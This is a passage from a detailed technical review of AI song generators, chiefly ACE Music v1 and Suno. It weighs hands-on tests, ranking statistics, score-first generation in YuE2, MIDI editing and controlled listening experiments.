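The reviewer then ran four rounds of prompts on ACE Music alone to see what someone with no music theory or arranging skills could do with it. In the first round, ACE's writing assistant wrote the lyrics and the reviewer described each style only roughly.

| Round | What the reviewer tried | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign languages | An English song, a Japanese anime theme and a samba, then Thai, Singaporean and Indonesian styles | Each style was easy to recognize |
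| Background music | An instrumental track for a restaurant | Usable, and "very familiar" |
| Unusual styles | African instrumental music, psychedelic space rock, a sacred choir | Surprisingly good |
| Chinese | A rap with dense lyrics, plus a Hong Kong-style song from ACE's own demos | Clear diction and a catchy hook in the rap; a convincing period voice in the demo |

Each request took less than a minute, so a disappointing pair of songs cost little time.

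On 20 November 网易 carried another hands-on test, with similar results. The reviewer asked for a ballad about friends who once told each other everything, drifted apart and met again by chance. The song had a catchy melody, vivid lyrics and emotion that built gradually. In the funk track about a day off, the rhythm guitar, keyboard and slap bass fitted together, and the arrangement was layered but didn't sound crowded. The K-pop song passed short phrases from one voice to another and included a low, taunting rap. The reviewer thought it sounded like an established girl group with a big production behind it.

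The reviewer knew which model had made these three songs and had no Suno versions to compare them with, so the praise shows that ACE can make a good funk track but not that it makes a better one than Suno. Both Chinese articles also celebrate ACE's rise, so some enthusiasm is to be expected.

### Singing and diction

Praise for the vocals is the best-supported finding in the reviews, partly because it began well before ACE Music v1. In November 2024, Sound On Sound found that ACE Studio could produce natural human vocals, and its later review of version 2 again put the singing first. In October 2026, 硅星人 tried Miya, ACE's product for making joke songs, and praised the clear diction in a rap battle between a Beijing and a Shanghai character, though ACE had chosen that example. These are different products, and their models may differ too, but several reviewers have singled out the vocals over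 two years.

For 量子位's Chinese test, the reviewer asked for a rap so dense that even a human performer might be hard to follow, and still found the words clear. A native listener is well placed to judge this, although words are easier to make out when the listener has already seen the lyrics.

The same reviewer still concluded that Chinese songs had more room for improvement than foreign ones. The article attributes this to a shortage of good singing data, the difficulty of matching lyrics precisely to sound, and the tones of Chinese. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch helps determine which word it is, but in a song the melody also sets the pitch. Rap is closer to speech and largely avoids this conflict, so a model could rap clearly in Chinese but sing it less well.

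A simpler explanation, which the reviewer partly admits, is that someone who doesn't understand Thai or Indonesian won't notice a mangled word in either. The Chinese songs had a much stricter listener, so they might have seemed weaker even if the model sang equally well in every language. Native speakers would have to judge the other songs before anyone could say that Chinese is ACE's weak point.

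### Niche genres and creativity

Lanz and 量子位 seem to disagree about niche genres. Lanz found weaker results, but 量子位's reviewer enjoyed all three unusual pieces. The African track had a rhythm that made the reviewer want to sway, and it seemed ideal for writing to. The space rock reminded the reviewer of early Pink Floyd. The choral piece sounded solemn, opening with a low voice that the choir gradually spread out around.

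The reviewers most likely disagreed because they wanted different things from the music. A listener who wants recognizable space rock would count a resemblance to early Pink Floyd as a success, but one who wants creativity may fault the same track for sounding like music made more than fifty years ago.

Powell (2026), in *Who Is AI Music For?*, makes a similar complaint about Google's Lyria 3 Pro. When asked for ska punk, it produces a song that sounds like ska punk but not like any particular band, the sort of thing an unnamed group plays at a party in a college film. Powell calls this "competent at mediocrity" and adds that nobody would notice such a song in a coffee shop. The restaurant track from ACE Music fits this description well. The reviewer thought they might have heard it before in a clothes shop, which would be a serious flaw in an album track but is acceptable for restaurant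 music.

ACE Music v1 should win about 66% of votes against Lyria 3 Pro, so evaluators clearly prefer it. But that preference could come from better voices and cleaner sound, and its music could still be just as generic as Lyria's.

The reviewer's expertise probably matters as well. "African instrumental music" covers a whole continent, so a reviewer listening as a non-specialist will accept a wide range of results. Someone who plays Malian guitar music would notice if the tuning or rhythm were wrong. The African and space rock pieces also had no singing to get wrong, and singing style is what fans of many niche genres know best.

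Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, because song quality varies from one request to the next. ACE can probably imitate the surface features of an unusual genre well enough to please a casual listener. Lanz's criticism is a reason to doubt that it would satisfy a fan of the genre, or anyone hoping for something new.

### How a formulaic model can win votes

In each vote, a listener hears one song from each of two models, so a single comparison can't reveal whether a model builds every chorus the same way. Regular evaluators hear the same model again, but with 14 models in the ranking and votes spread evenly, only about one comparison in seven includes a song from ACE, and they don't know which song is ACE's. By contrast, a subscriber who makes 30 songs in a week with one model hears the patterns it repeats.

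The voting also rewards reliability more than brilliance. Suppose a safe model's songs all deserve six out of ten, while an adventurous model's songs deserve nine 45% of the time and four otherwise. The adventurous model has the higher average, 6.25, but the safe model wins 55% of the votes and finishes 35 points ahead, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If users can generate two songs and keep the better one, the adventurous model beats a safe song about 70% of the time.

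Catchiness may have a similar effect. 量子位 and 硅星人 both describe a song from an ACE product as "brainwashing", a Chinese term for a tune that sticks in the head. The song that 硅星人 made with Miya, which mocked a blogger for reposting other people's work, was catchy because it repeated its melody in the chorus. Repetition makes a song easy to like on first hearing, and the ranking measures first hearings. A listener might want something else after twenty such songs.

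Lanz's criticism is compatible with ACE's first place because the overall score is an average across genres. If 80% of the prompts were for mainstream music and ACE won 55% of those votes against Suno v6, it could have won only 41.5% of the votes on the other prompts and still reached its overall score of 52.3%.

ACE's training data could also push the model towards safe choices. In October, 硅星人 reported that ACE had collected about 500,000 preference pairs, each recording which of two generated songs a user preferred, and that it trained its in-house model on user data. A model trained to make what most people choose tends to learn the common taste. However, these choices come from ACE Studio, whose users are mostly serious musicians and may favour less conventional songs than the general public does. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger.

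The ranking also leaves out v6-wild, which Shulman offers to people looking for surprises. A musician who shares Lanz's complaint would probably learn more from comparing ACE Music with v6-wild than with the flagship.

Preferring a song is also different from wanting to hear it again. When Kim and colleagues presented their Music Arena, they warned that controlled listening tests differ from enjoying music in the real world. Powell predicts that few people will willingly listen to much AI music unless the models become far better at novelty, because none of the songs will become anyone's new favourite. ACE's result doesn't test that prediction, because every vote is between two AI songs.

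### What a few songs can show

Three pairs are almost no evidence of which model people prefer on average. At the vote share implied by the ranking, ACE would win all three about 14% of the time and Suno about 11%. A single listener would need to judge about 1,800 pairs to bring the margin of error down to the size of ACE's lead. Playing them in full, at three minutes a song, would take around 180 hours.

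The three good songs 量子位 got when it tested African music, space rock and choral singing are also weak evidence that ACE is reliable in unusual styles. A model that succeeded only 37% of the time would still produce three good songs in a row in one test out of 20. If the reviewer kept the better of two songs each time, a success rate of 21% per song would give the same odds. So most of ACE's songs in such styles could still be poor.

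A small test is better at showing what a model can do at all. One clear performance of a very dense Chinese rap proves that ACE Music v1 can produce one, even if it often fails. Small tests can also catch common faults. If half of a model's songs had the floating, electronic vocal sound that the reviewer heard from Suno, a listener would have an 87.5% chance of hearing it at least once in three songs. The reviewer's remark is therefore worth taking seriously as a description of Suno's voices, if others hear the same thing without knowing which model made the song.

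A user choosing between the two services can run a test more relevant to them than the ranking or the reviews. A reggae songwriter, for example, could send ten of their own prompts to both models, take the first song from each, and have a friend hide which model made which. If the songwriter preferred the same model in nine or ten of the pairs, the result would probably not be luck, because equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 2% of the time. A six-to-four result would leave the question open, and the songwriter could reasonably choose on price or editing features instead.

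## Writing the score before the audio, MIDI export and note-level editing

In finished audio, a wrong chord is even harder to correct than a wrong note, because the bass, guitar and keyboard all play it and the singer's note may clash with its replacement. Regenerating the whole song may also change the tune and the singer. Some services can regenerate just the chorus, but that may change other things in it too.

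ACE's method of writing the score before the audio is called Symbolic CoT. According to 量子位, the score is editable and contains notes, beats and chords. CoT stands for chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The answer depends on those steps, so changing one can change the answer. Similarly, changing a chord in the score should change it in every instrument that plays it.

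The general idea is older than this method, though 量子位 and DoNews both call the method original. M-A-P cites Seed-Music, a 2024 system that turned lead sheets into songs, although its developers released few details and no code. ACE had also used a simpler plan before. *ACE-Step 1.5* describes a language model that plans the song and a diffusion model that renders it by turning noise into sound step by step. M-A-P says this plan covers tempo, key, duration and structure. Symbolic CoT apparently adds the notes and chords.

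### What users can edit and export

| Function | Status in ACE Music v1 |
|---|---|
| Setting the lyrics, melody and chords before generation | Available in custom mode, according to 量子位 |
| An editable score that the model writes before the audio | Both 量子位 and DoNews report it |
| Letting an agent based on GPT or Claude write and revise the score | Both report it, and ACE has demonstrated it with Claude |
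| Changing one note in a finished song | 量子位 doesn't describe trying it |
| Downloading the audio | Requires the Creator plan |
| Exporting the score as MIDI | Unconfirmed |

There is less evidence for note-level control than for good singing. 量子位's reviewer used custom mode for lyrics and styles but doesn't report trying to move a note and regenerate the song. Neither article's description of Symbolic CoT mentions a way to download the score, as MIDI or in any other format. Producers who want to load the melody into their own software may find after subscribing that they can't.

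ACE offers note editing in ACE Studio, its separate desktop program. ACE Studio's *Editing Notes* explains how to create, select, move and resize MIDI notes with the mouse. Someone who searches for ACE and MIDI could easily mistake these instructions for a description of ACE Music v1.

A user could try to combine the two products. ACE Studio can split a recording into separate tracks, and its Vocal To MIDI function extracts the pitches and words from a sung line. The user could then correct a note and have one of ACE Studio's voices sing the line. However, Walden recommends a clean recording without harmonies, reverb or delay, and the vocal in a finished song usually has some of these. The corrected line would also be in a different voice. This route wouldn't fix the wrong chord either, because in the version Walden reviewed, changing a chord on the program's chord track didn't change the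 vocals, instruments or existing audio.

### From prompt to song in YuE2

ACE does not appear to have published the architecture of ACE Music v1. The closest published model is YuE2, which M-A-P released in September 2026. ACE's chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, led the project, and Guo contributed. YuE2 is a different model, however. M-A-P's expert listeners clearly preferred Suno v6 to YuE2, while ACE Music v1 scored slightly above Suno v6 in the vocal ranking. YuE2 shows one way to build a model that writes a score first, but ACE's model may work differently.

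M-A-P summarizes YuE2 in one equation:

p(s, c, z | y) = p(s, c | y) × p(z | y, s, c)

- y is what the user supplies: a text description and lyrics.
- s is the score, in ABC notation.
- c is a series of semantic tokens, codes that describe the music from moment to moment.
- z is a series of acoustic latents, lists of numbers that a decoder can turn into sound.

The left side is the probability of a particular score, token series and sound, given the user's request. The right side splits this into two steps, in which YuE2 first produces a score and tokens that suit the request, and then a sound that suits all three. Any joint probability can be split this way, so the equation would be true of other models too. The useful part is M-A-P's choice of s, which a musician can read and change.

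YuE2 writes the score one token at a time, as a language model writes text. It starts with the tempo, metre and key, followed by section labels, chord symbols and separate melody lines for voice and instruments. It doesn't write out the drums, the bass line or the full accompaniment, so a user can't fix a drum fill by editing the score. YuE2 isn't forced to produce valid notation, but it nearly always does. In one test, 4 of 384 scores broke off early and were unusable.

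YuE2 then produces 25 semantic tokens for each second of music, choosing each from 32,768 possibilities. A three-minute song has 4,500. The tokens carry musical detail that is awkward to write in a lead sheet. M-A-P trained the tokenizer, the program that extracts these tokens from recordings, to preserve information about the lyrics, the pitches and the spectrum of the sound. The tokens take up 375 bits per second, about 1/850 of the data rate of the MP3s that Artificial Analysis plays to its evaluators.

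**The acoustic latents** supply the remaining detail, with 64 numbers for each of the same 25 steps per second. YuE2 refines the latents for the whole song together, rather than generating them from left to right, using a method called flow matching. During training, M-A-P mixes the latents of a real recording with noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the recording to the noise. To make a new song, YuE2 starts from pure noise and follows that direction backwards in small steps. A decoder then turns each set of 64 numbers into 1,920 samples per stereo channel, at 48 kHz.

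All three stages take place in one network of about 3.58 billion parameters. In each of its 28 layers, one set of weights handles the score and semantic tokens and another handles the acoustic latents. The two sets share an attention step, in which each position in the sequence draws on information from other positions. A mask determines which positions are available:

| Position being computed | Text, score and semantic tokens | Acoustic latents |
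|---|---|---|
| Score or semantic token | Earlier ones only | None |
| Acoustic latent | All | All |

The empty cell at the top right matters most during training, when the network processes a finished recording together with its score. If the score positions had access to the recording, the network could learn to copy the notes from it. That would be useless for a new song, which has no recording yet.

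The mask also prevents YuE2 from revising the finished score if the audio turns out badly. If a high note sounds strained, a person or another program has to lower it in the score and have YuE2 generate the audio again.

M-A-P trained YuE2 on about 346,000 hours of music. The training mixed four tasks in equal proportions: generating audio with both the score and the semantic tokens, with only the score, with only the semantic tokens, and with neither. M-A-P could therefore compare songs that the same model made with and without a written plan, and its listeners preferred the planned ones.

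YuE2 can also start from a score that it didn't write:

| Task | Source of the score | What YuE2 generates |
|---|---|---|
| New song | YuE2 writes it from the prompt and lyrics | Score, semantic tokens and sound |
| Edit | The user changes an existing score | Semantic tokens and sound |
| Cover version | Another model transcribes a recording | Semantic tokens and sound |

The score also seems to decide much of a song's style. Yu, Ma and Xia (2026), in *Music Circuit*, had YuE2 set the same lyrics as pop, metal, funk, blues and country. They supplied or withheld the style description separately at each of the three stages, and measured the style of the audio with CLAP, a model that scores how well a recording matches a text. About three quarters of the description's effect came from the score stage. This is surprising for a score without drums or guitar tone, but tempo, key, rhythm and chords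 evidently go a long way. The five styles are very distinct, so the share might be smaller for two closely related ones. (Xia also contributed to YuE2.)

### Where the training scores come from

YuE2 needs recordings paired with scores to learn to write and perform scores. Most recordings have no score, so M-A-P built a transcription model, SheetSage2, to write the missing ones.

M-A-P trained SheetSage2 in two steps. It first trained a simpler model, the Prober, on recordings that people had annotated and on audio made from MIDI files. Few of these datasets have every type of label (one might have chords but no melody), so the training skipped whatever a dataset lacked. M-A-P then used the Prober to label 441,094 real recordings, about 28,400 hours of music, and trained SheetSage2 using only those labels. SheetSage2 was more accurate than the Prober on 10 of 15 measures.

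SheetSage2 outputs a timed list of beats, metre, key, chords, sections and notes, and marks each note as vocal or instrumental. A conventional program turns the list into ABC notation.

These scores contain many mistakes. SheetSage2's accuracy for vocal melodies was 82.5% on one collection of pop recordings and 67.1% on a collection of rock songs, even though the test ignored octave errors. Its accuracy for chords was 64.5% on jazz recordings and 90.1% on its best set. YuE2 therefore trained on many songs whose score didn't quite match the sound, which may have taught it to follow a score a little loosely.

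SheetSage2 also recognizes only five metres (2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 3/8 and 6/8) and places notes on a grid of quarter beats. It would have to write a math rock song in 5/4 as alternating bars of 3/4 and 2/4. Triplets, which divide a beat into three, don't fit the grid exactly. ABC notation can express both 5/4 and triplets, but YuE2 was trained on scores that lacked them, so a user who writes a 5/4 bar is giving it something it wasn't trained on. It isn't known whether ACE Music v1 has similar limits.

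### Changing one note

Here is a short tune in ABC notation, with a single bar:

```
X:1
M:4/4
L:1/4
Q:1/4=120
K:C
"C" C E G2 |
```

The first line numbers the tune. The next four give the metre, the basic note length (a quarter note), the tempo (120 quarter notes a minute) and the key (C major). The last line is the music. The letter in quotation marks is the chord, and the melody is C, E and G, with the G held twice as long. The bar lasts two seconds.

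The same melody is three events in MIDI. MIDI numbers the pitches, with middle C as 60, and also requires a loudness for each note. The ABC bar doesn't specify loudness, so every note here gets 80 out of 127.

| Note | Pitch | Start | Length | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 0.0 s | 0.5 s | 80 |
| E | 64 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 80 |
| G | 67 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 80 |

Now suppose the songwriter wants the melody to end on A. In ABC, the G becomes an A. In MIDI, 67 becomes 69. The songwriter may also want an A minor chord, since C, E and A are exactly its notes. In ABC, this is another small change:

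```
"Am" C E A2 |
```

MIDI has no ordinary event for a chord name, so the accompaniment is written out as individual notes. To change the chord in that bar, the songwriter has to find every G and move it up to A. The edit is easier for a language model working in ABC, because it can replace one chord name and leave the accompaniment to the song generator.

The two formats also differ in how much has to be regenerated after an edit. With MIDI and an ordinary software instrument, only the changed notes sound different. YuE2 keeps the revised score but regenerates everything else. The changed melody note lasts one second, which corresponds to 25 semantic tokens and 25 sets of acoustic latents, but for a three-minute song YuE2 regenerates all 4,500 of each, producing a new performance of the whole song.

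YuE2 also makes the new recording from only the style description, the lyrics and the revised score, without using the old recording. The melody and chords outside the edit should stay nearly the same, and M-A-P's tests suggest that they mostly do. But the score doesn't specify the singer's exact voice, the drum fills or the breaths between phrases, so correcting one note could change any of them. Keeping the random choices the same during generation may reduce the differences, but it can't guarantee the same performance.

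The most important open question about ACE Music v1's note-level control is probably whether it has this problem. ACE may have designed it to keep the unchanged parts of a recording. If it instead works like YuE2, it is better suited to settling the composition before the user becomes attached to a particular performance.

### Editing by a language-model agent

Most people who type one-sentence prompts can't read ABC notation, but a language model can read it and edit the score for them. 量子位 describes a test in which ACE's team asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a medley of classic Chinese pop songs from around 2000. Claude researched eight songs online, including 晴天 (Sunny Day), 童话 (Fairy Tale) and 江南 (Jiangnan), and picked out their best-known choruses. It gave them a common tempo and key, planned the transitions and wrote an 88-bar score. It then called ACE Music to produce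 a five-minute recording.

The figures are plausible for a medley of ballads. Eight songs in 88 bars is 11 bars each, enough for an eight-bar chorus and a short transition. With four beats to the bar, 88 bars in five minutes is about 70 beats a minute.

A medley is a good test of note-level control because a text prompt alone can't reliably produce a particular existing tune, and anyone who knows 晴天 will notice a wrong note. It is weaker evidence of Claude's skill as a composer, since the tunes already existed. ACE also chose this single example, and 量子位 doesn't report how many attempts it took or how many notes were wrong.

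In a more interactive M-A-P project, a researcher and a language-model agent turned a song called "The Last Train" from Mandarin pop into English jazz. The researcher said what to change, the agent revised the score, style description and lyrics, and YuE2 generated each version in full. They changed the harmony, melodic phrasing and lyrics, and added a saxophone interlude based on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The published account has nine steps and 14 recordings, including alternatives and corrections.

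The agent could change the chords and phrasing as well as replace "pop" with "jazz" in the style description. Changing only the description would have been much less work, but if most of a song's style comes from its score, as Yu and colleagues found, a pop score would still make the result sound more like pop.

The researcher still did the listening and chose the final recording. M-A-P selected the nine steps for publication, so the steps don't show how often the agent misunderstood a request. The case does suggest a practical way to divide the work, in which the user listens and says what is wrong, and the agent finds the bars to change.

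### Suno's MIDI and editing functions

Suno users can also control notes. On 4 November 2026, a week before Artificial Analysis announced ACE's first place, Suno's *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026) introduced a way to start songs from a MIDI file. Users add the file to the prompt and describe how to use it. They can ask for a string quartet that plays the notes exactly as written, for example, or for a new piece that develops one motif from the file.

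A MIDI file can hold up to 16 channels, so it can include a bass line and inner parts that YuE2's lead sheet leaves out. Suno's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the model follows these parts. At first, the MIDI function works only with the less predictable v6-wild, not with the more precise flagship. Subscribers to either paid plan can use it.

The more expensive Premier plan includes Suno Studio, where users can edit individual notes. Phipps (2026), in *Introducing Studio 2.0*, calls MIDI the most requested addition to the program. Since August, users have been able to import, record and edit MIDI on the timeline and use a MIDI clip as a prompt for new audio. According to Suno's help page, dragging an audio clip onto a MIDI track transcribes it into notes. Users can correct those notes in an editor and then ask for an audio "cover" of the result.

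A Suno subscriber can therefore generate a part, turn it into notes, correct a note and generate the part again. ACE Music v1 is supposed to write the notes before it makes the audio, so it shouldn't need transcription, which can introduce errors. The help page also warns that some newly generated clips land slightly ahead of or behind the beat, and recommends checking them against the metronome.

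It is unclear whether Studio can still export MIDI. *Suno Introduces Suno Studio*, the 2025 press release for the first version, says users can export separate tracks as audio and MIDI. The help page for version 2.0 lists only WAV and MP3. Suno may have removed the function, or the list may be incomplete.

Many corrections don't require editing notes, because v6 accepts edits in plain language. If these edits leave the rest of the song intact, as Shulman says, they are better than YuE2's method for a user who wants to keep the singer, but worse for changing a G to an A in bar 37, because a request in words may not be precise enough. Ideally, a user could change one note and keep the rest of the recording, but neither company has published a test showing that its song generator can do this.

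### Turning finished audio into MIDI

People who already have a finished song can try to recover its notes with a transcription model, whichever song generator made it. On 16 November 2026, kobimusic's *introducing dettato* (2026) presented Dettato, a small open model that scored higher than three other recent systems:

| Measure | Dettato | Mirelo A2M v1.1 Pro | MuScriptor | YourMT3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
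| Note starts | 70.8 | 67.1 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| Pitches sounding at each moment | 79.1 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 63.9 |
| Note ends | 40.9 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| Drums | 52.5 | 41.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Average | 60.8 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 45.7 |

Each figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of real notes the model finds with the share of its notes that are real. If both shares are 70.8%, Dettato misses or misplaces about 290 notes in a 1,000-note piece and adds about 290 that aren't there. A musician could use the result as a draft but would have a lot to correct.

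AI songs with vocals may well be harder to transcribe than these averages suggest, since the averages come from one orchestral, one classical and one royalty-free collection. On a separate set of pop recordings, Dettato averaged 54.0 for note starts, sounding pitches and note ends, compared with 91.3 on a small set of Bach pieces. Its developer warns that it is poor at telling instruments apart, which matters to anyone who wants only the singer's melody. The output is a record of a performance, not readable sheet music, for which the developer recommends other products.

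Extracting just the melody is easier. SheetSage2's 82.5% result for vocal melodies isn't directly comparable, because that test ignored octaves and note lengths, but it is closer to what a songwriter needs. Even so, in a song with 200 sung notes, about 35 would be missing or wrong. The songwriter would have to correct them before changing the one note they disliked, or the new recording might repeat the errors. A score written before the audio would let them go straight to that note, provided the singer had followed the score.

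## Listening experiments on planning a song as a score

Users can edit a score, so writing one first could be worthwhile even if the songs sounded no better. A ranking of finished products can't show whether writing a score also improves the music, because the products differ in many other ways. The cleanest test is to compare songs made by one model with and without a score. M-A-P did this with YuE2, which was trained to do both.

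### The same model with and without a score

The test used 192 requests from real users, 94 in Chinese and 98 in English. For each request, YuE2 made two songs after first writing a score with the melody and chords, and two without a score. All four songs used the same lyrics, model weights and sound decoder. The score was the only intended difference. From each pair, speech recognition software then picked the song with fewer mistakes in the words.

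The judges came from a paid panel of 62 people with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research. They compared the songs blind and in random order, and had to play at least 30 seconds of each, three times the minimum in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Five of every 32 questions were hidden checks, such as two identical recordings, and a batch failed if more than one check was answered wrong. M-A-P kept 212 comparisons, about one for each pair of songs.

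| Criterion | Preferred the song with a score | Tie | Preferred the song without | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 49.3% | 16.1% | 34.6% | 0.7% |
| Musicality | 45.0% | 25.6% | 29.4% | 1.4% |
| Audio quality | 41.4% | 31.4% | 27.1% | 2% |
| Accompaniment | 42.5% | 26.9% | 30.7% | 4% |
| Fit to the request | 37.0% | 37.0% | 26.1% | 7% |
| Vocals | 41.4% | 27.1% | 31.4% | 9% |

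If ties count as half a vote for each side, the planned songs won 57.3% of the votes. That is a lead of about 51 Elo points, roughly three times ACE's lead over Suno v6. The 95% interval runs from about 15 to 90 points, so planning probably helped, but the gain could have been small or large.

The results for individual criteria are less certain. Testing six criteria makes it more likely that at least one will show a striking result by chance, and a strict correction would require a probability below 0.8%. Only overall quality meets that threshold. The planned songs were ahead on all six criteria, which is encouraging, but the same people answered all six questions, and someone who likes a song may rate everything about it more highly. The gain in vocals, which reviewers praise most in ACE, could easily be due to chance.

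M-A-P also tried a shorter score, with the melody but no chords. It won 53.7% of the votes against no score, and the full score won 52.4% against the shorter one. Neither result is clear on its own, but they add up to about 42 points, close to the 51 measured directly between the full score and no score. The melody and the chords may therefore each contribute to the gain.

In a smaller test, four members of the panel judged melody, chord progression and overall quality separately for 100 pairs, with two people hearing each pair. They preferred the planned song's melody in 44% of judgments and the unplanned song's in 29.5%. For chords, the figures were 39% and 21%. The results make sense because a lead sheet specifies melody and chords, but four listeners are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

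In one published pair, for example, the planned song's verse varies a pattern of two low notes and two high ones, and its chorus brings the pattern back an octave higher. In the unplanned song, the same four notes, B, D, E and E, occur four times in the verse, and the chorus is less connected to them. The unplanned song also ends abruptly, while the planned one repeats its closing line.

The experiment shows that YuE2 does better with a score than without one, but not that learning to write scores is the best use of a model's training. Only half of YuE2's training tasks left out the score, and a model trained entirely without one might have done better than YuE2 does with its score switched off. Some of the benefit might also come from the extra computation used to write the score.

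M-A-P tested its own model, and ACE's chief scientist led the project, so the result isn't independent. But the model and prompts are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Other ways to plan

Qwen-Music, a song generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, can plan just the sung melody instead of a score, in a step called Melody-CoT. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan with 6.25 melody tokens per second. Each token gives a pitch as its distance in semitones from the middle of the song's vocal range, or marks a moment without singing. This rate is too low to capture vibrato and ornaments. The plan also leaves out chords and skips sections without lyrics.

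The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* credits Melody-CoT with better creativity, musicality and structure, but doesn't compare new songs made with and without it. In a blind test, 50 people with experience making or producing music preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5.5 in 50.3% of votes. The test evaluated the whole system, and the planning step is optional, so the result is little evidence of whether planning helps. Ruibin Yuan, ACE's chief scientist, is also a core contributor to Qwen-Music, so it is less surprising that the two projects had similar ideas.

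*Open-Qwen-Music* (Yu and Yang, 2026), an outside reconstruction, doesn't settle the matter either. It includes code for melody planning, but its final model generates songs without planning the melody. Yu and Yang trained the model on excerpts of at most 30 seconds, where a plan for a whole song would help little.

Other models plan the arrangement. *SketchSong* (2026) describes one that first writes a coarse sketch of how the sections, dynamics and layers of sound develop. *SongSculpt* (2026) turns the user's request into an ordered plan for each section, which the user can revise before the model makes any audio. M-A-P compared YuE2's score only with a shorter score and no score, so it might be better or worse than these plans.

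### YuE2 against commercial models

The same panel compared YuE2 with six commercial models, including Suno v6. M-A-P entered YuE2 in two ways. In the standard comparison, every model made two songs for each request, and the panel heard the one with fewer lyric mistakes. In the other, called best-of-8, YuE2 made eight songs for each request, while the commercial models still made two.

Choosing the best of eight songs can help a model more than choosing the better of two. If the choice matched the listener's taste perfectly, the chosen song would beat a random song from an equally good model eight times out of nine, a lead of about 360 points. If the choice were unrelated to the listener's taste, it would give no advantage.

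M-A-P used automatic judges to choose among the candidate songs. It first discarded any song that another candidate beat overall on musicality, fit to the request and lyric accuracy. It then kept the songs close to the highest musicality score, narrowed these to the ones that best fitted the request, and picked the one with the fewest lyric mistakes.

The first two columns of figures show the votes for YuE2 and its opponent in the best-of-8 test. The last two give YuE2's share with ties split equally.

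| Opponent | For YuE2 (best-of-8) | For the opponent | YuE2's share, best-of-8 | YuE2's share, best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v4.5 | 57.3% | 30.5% | 63.4% | 55.6% |
| Suno v5 | 40.4% | 39.9% | 50.2% | 45.8% |
| Mureka 9 | 41.1% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| Suno v6-wild | 39.9% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 51.2% |
| Suno v5.5 | 35.9% | 47.5% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| Suno v6 | 31.6% | 59.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
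| Average | | | 48.4% | 48.0% |

On average, the extra songs hardly helped. YuE2 did better against Suno v4.5 and v5 and worse against the three newer Suno models, but most of these changes could be due to chance. Its average share for musicality fell from 47.2% to 46.7%, although the procedure gave priority to musicality. The automatic judges were evidently poor at predicting which of the eight songs the experts would like.

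M-A-P's claim that YuE2 is nearly level with Suno v5 depends on a setup that favored YuE2, though it helped little overall. With two songs each, YuE2 trailed Suno v5 by less than the margin of error. The result against Mureka 9 was about the same with either setup.

Suno v6 was clearly better than YuE2 (best-of-8). Experts thought the two were about equal in audio quality, but YuE2 got only 34.8% of the votes for musicality, its worst result against v6 on any criterion. This is some evidence against the idea that a score is the key to good composition, since YuE2 had a score and still lost mainly on musicality.

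These votes also allow a rough check on the Artificial Analysis ranking. Based on their results against YuE2, Suno v6 was 60 to 90 points ahead of Mureka 9. The gap is 81 points in the Artificial Analysis ranking, which lists what is apparently the same model as Mureka V9. If the two scales are similar, YuE2 would score between about 1045 and 1075, close to Mureka V9 and Lyria 3.5 and around 100 points below ACE Music v1. Suno v6-wild, which the ranking leaves out, would be about 80 points below v6, too low to take first place from ACE Music v1. These estimates are loose because the panels and prompts differed and M-A-P supplied the lyrics.

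### Does the audio follow an edited score?

The case for editing is stronger. M-A-P first checked whether YuE2's songs follow the scores it writes for them, by transcribing the audio and having music experts correct the transcriptions. The melodies matched their scores by 94.6% and the chords by 92.5%. As a control, M-A-P compared each score with another song from the same request, and the melodies matched by only 21.6%.

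M-A-P then edited the scores and generated the songs again, twice for each edit. This produced 3,844 recordings, including unedited songs for comparison, and M-A-P kept them all, good or bad. The melody and rhythm edits covered up to four bars of the first chorus. The chord edits also started there but extended to matching phrases, so they covered 44% of the song on average.

| Change to the score | Followed in the new audio | Unedited melody that matched the score | Unedited chords that matched the score |
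|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the sung notes by two steps of the scale | 84.2% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Replace chords | 79.5% | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| Swap the lengths of neighbouring notes | 73.4% | 94.3% | 93.1% |

About one changed note in six therefore came out at the wrong pitch or went missing. A user who corrects one note would usually get the right note, and could try again if not. The figure for rhythm is probably too low, because M-A-P counted any note it couldn't reliably match to the score as a failure. Among the notes it could match, 91.4% had the new timing.

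Changes to the whole song also worked well. Transposed songs scored 90.6 out of 100 for being in the right key, with partial credit for closely related keys. The tempo was right in 75.9% of cases, or 95.7% if half, double, a third or triple the requested tempo also counted. Beat-detection software often confuses a tempo with its double, so some of the difference between the two figures may be measurement error.

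Outside the edited part, the song matched its score almost as well as an unedited song did. With a 93% match, about 14 of 200 sung notes differ from the score, but mostly because YuE2 follows any score loosely, not because of the edit. Automatic quality ratings also stayed about the same.

However, M-A-P compared the new recording with the score, not the old recording, so the experiment shows that YuE2 can keep a composition while changing part of it but doesn't show whether it keeps the performance.

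### When a score gets in the way

A score can also make a song worse, especially if it was written for another style. M-A-P had YuE2 make new versions of 948 songs in contrasting styles, using a transcription of each original as the score.

When YuE2 had the full score, software that recognizes cover versions ranked another performance of the same song first 71.3% of the time. When it had only the lyrics and the new style, this fell to 0.3%. But the automatic musicality rating rose from 5.10 with the full score to 5.49 without the chords and 5.69 with no score. The versions made without a score also fitted the new style better.

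M-A-P and the music experts it consulted attribute this to harmony, which is part of a song's style. The chords of a country ballad may not suit a funk song, and a model that has to keep them is less free to adapt the song. In the listening test that compared songs made with and without planning, YuE2 didn't have this problem because it could write a score to suit the request.

Qwen-Music has a similar trade-off. Its user can supply the melody of every sung section, or of just one section of each type, such as one verse and one chorus. The generated melody was off by an average of 1.48 semitones when the user supplied every section, compared with 1.80 for the shorter input. But songs made from the shorter input scored 7.34 out of 10 from an automatic judge for matching the requested genre, compared with 5.92 for songs made from the full melody.

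### Style, and a risk of sameness

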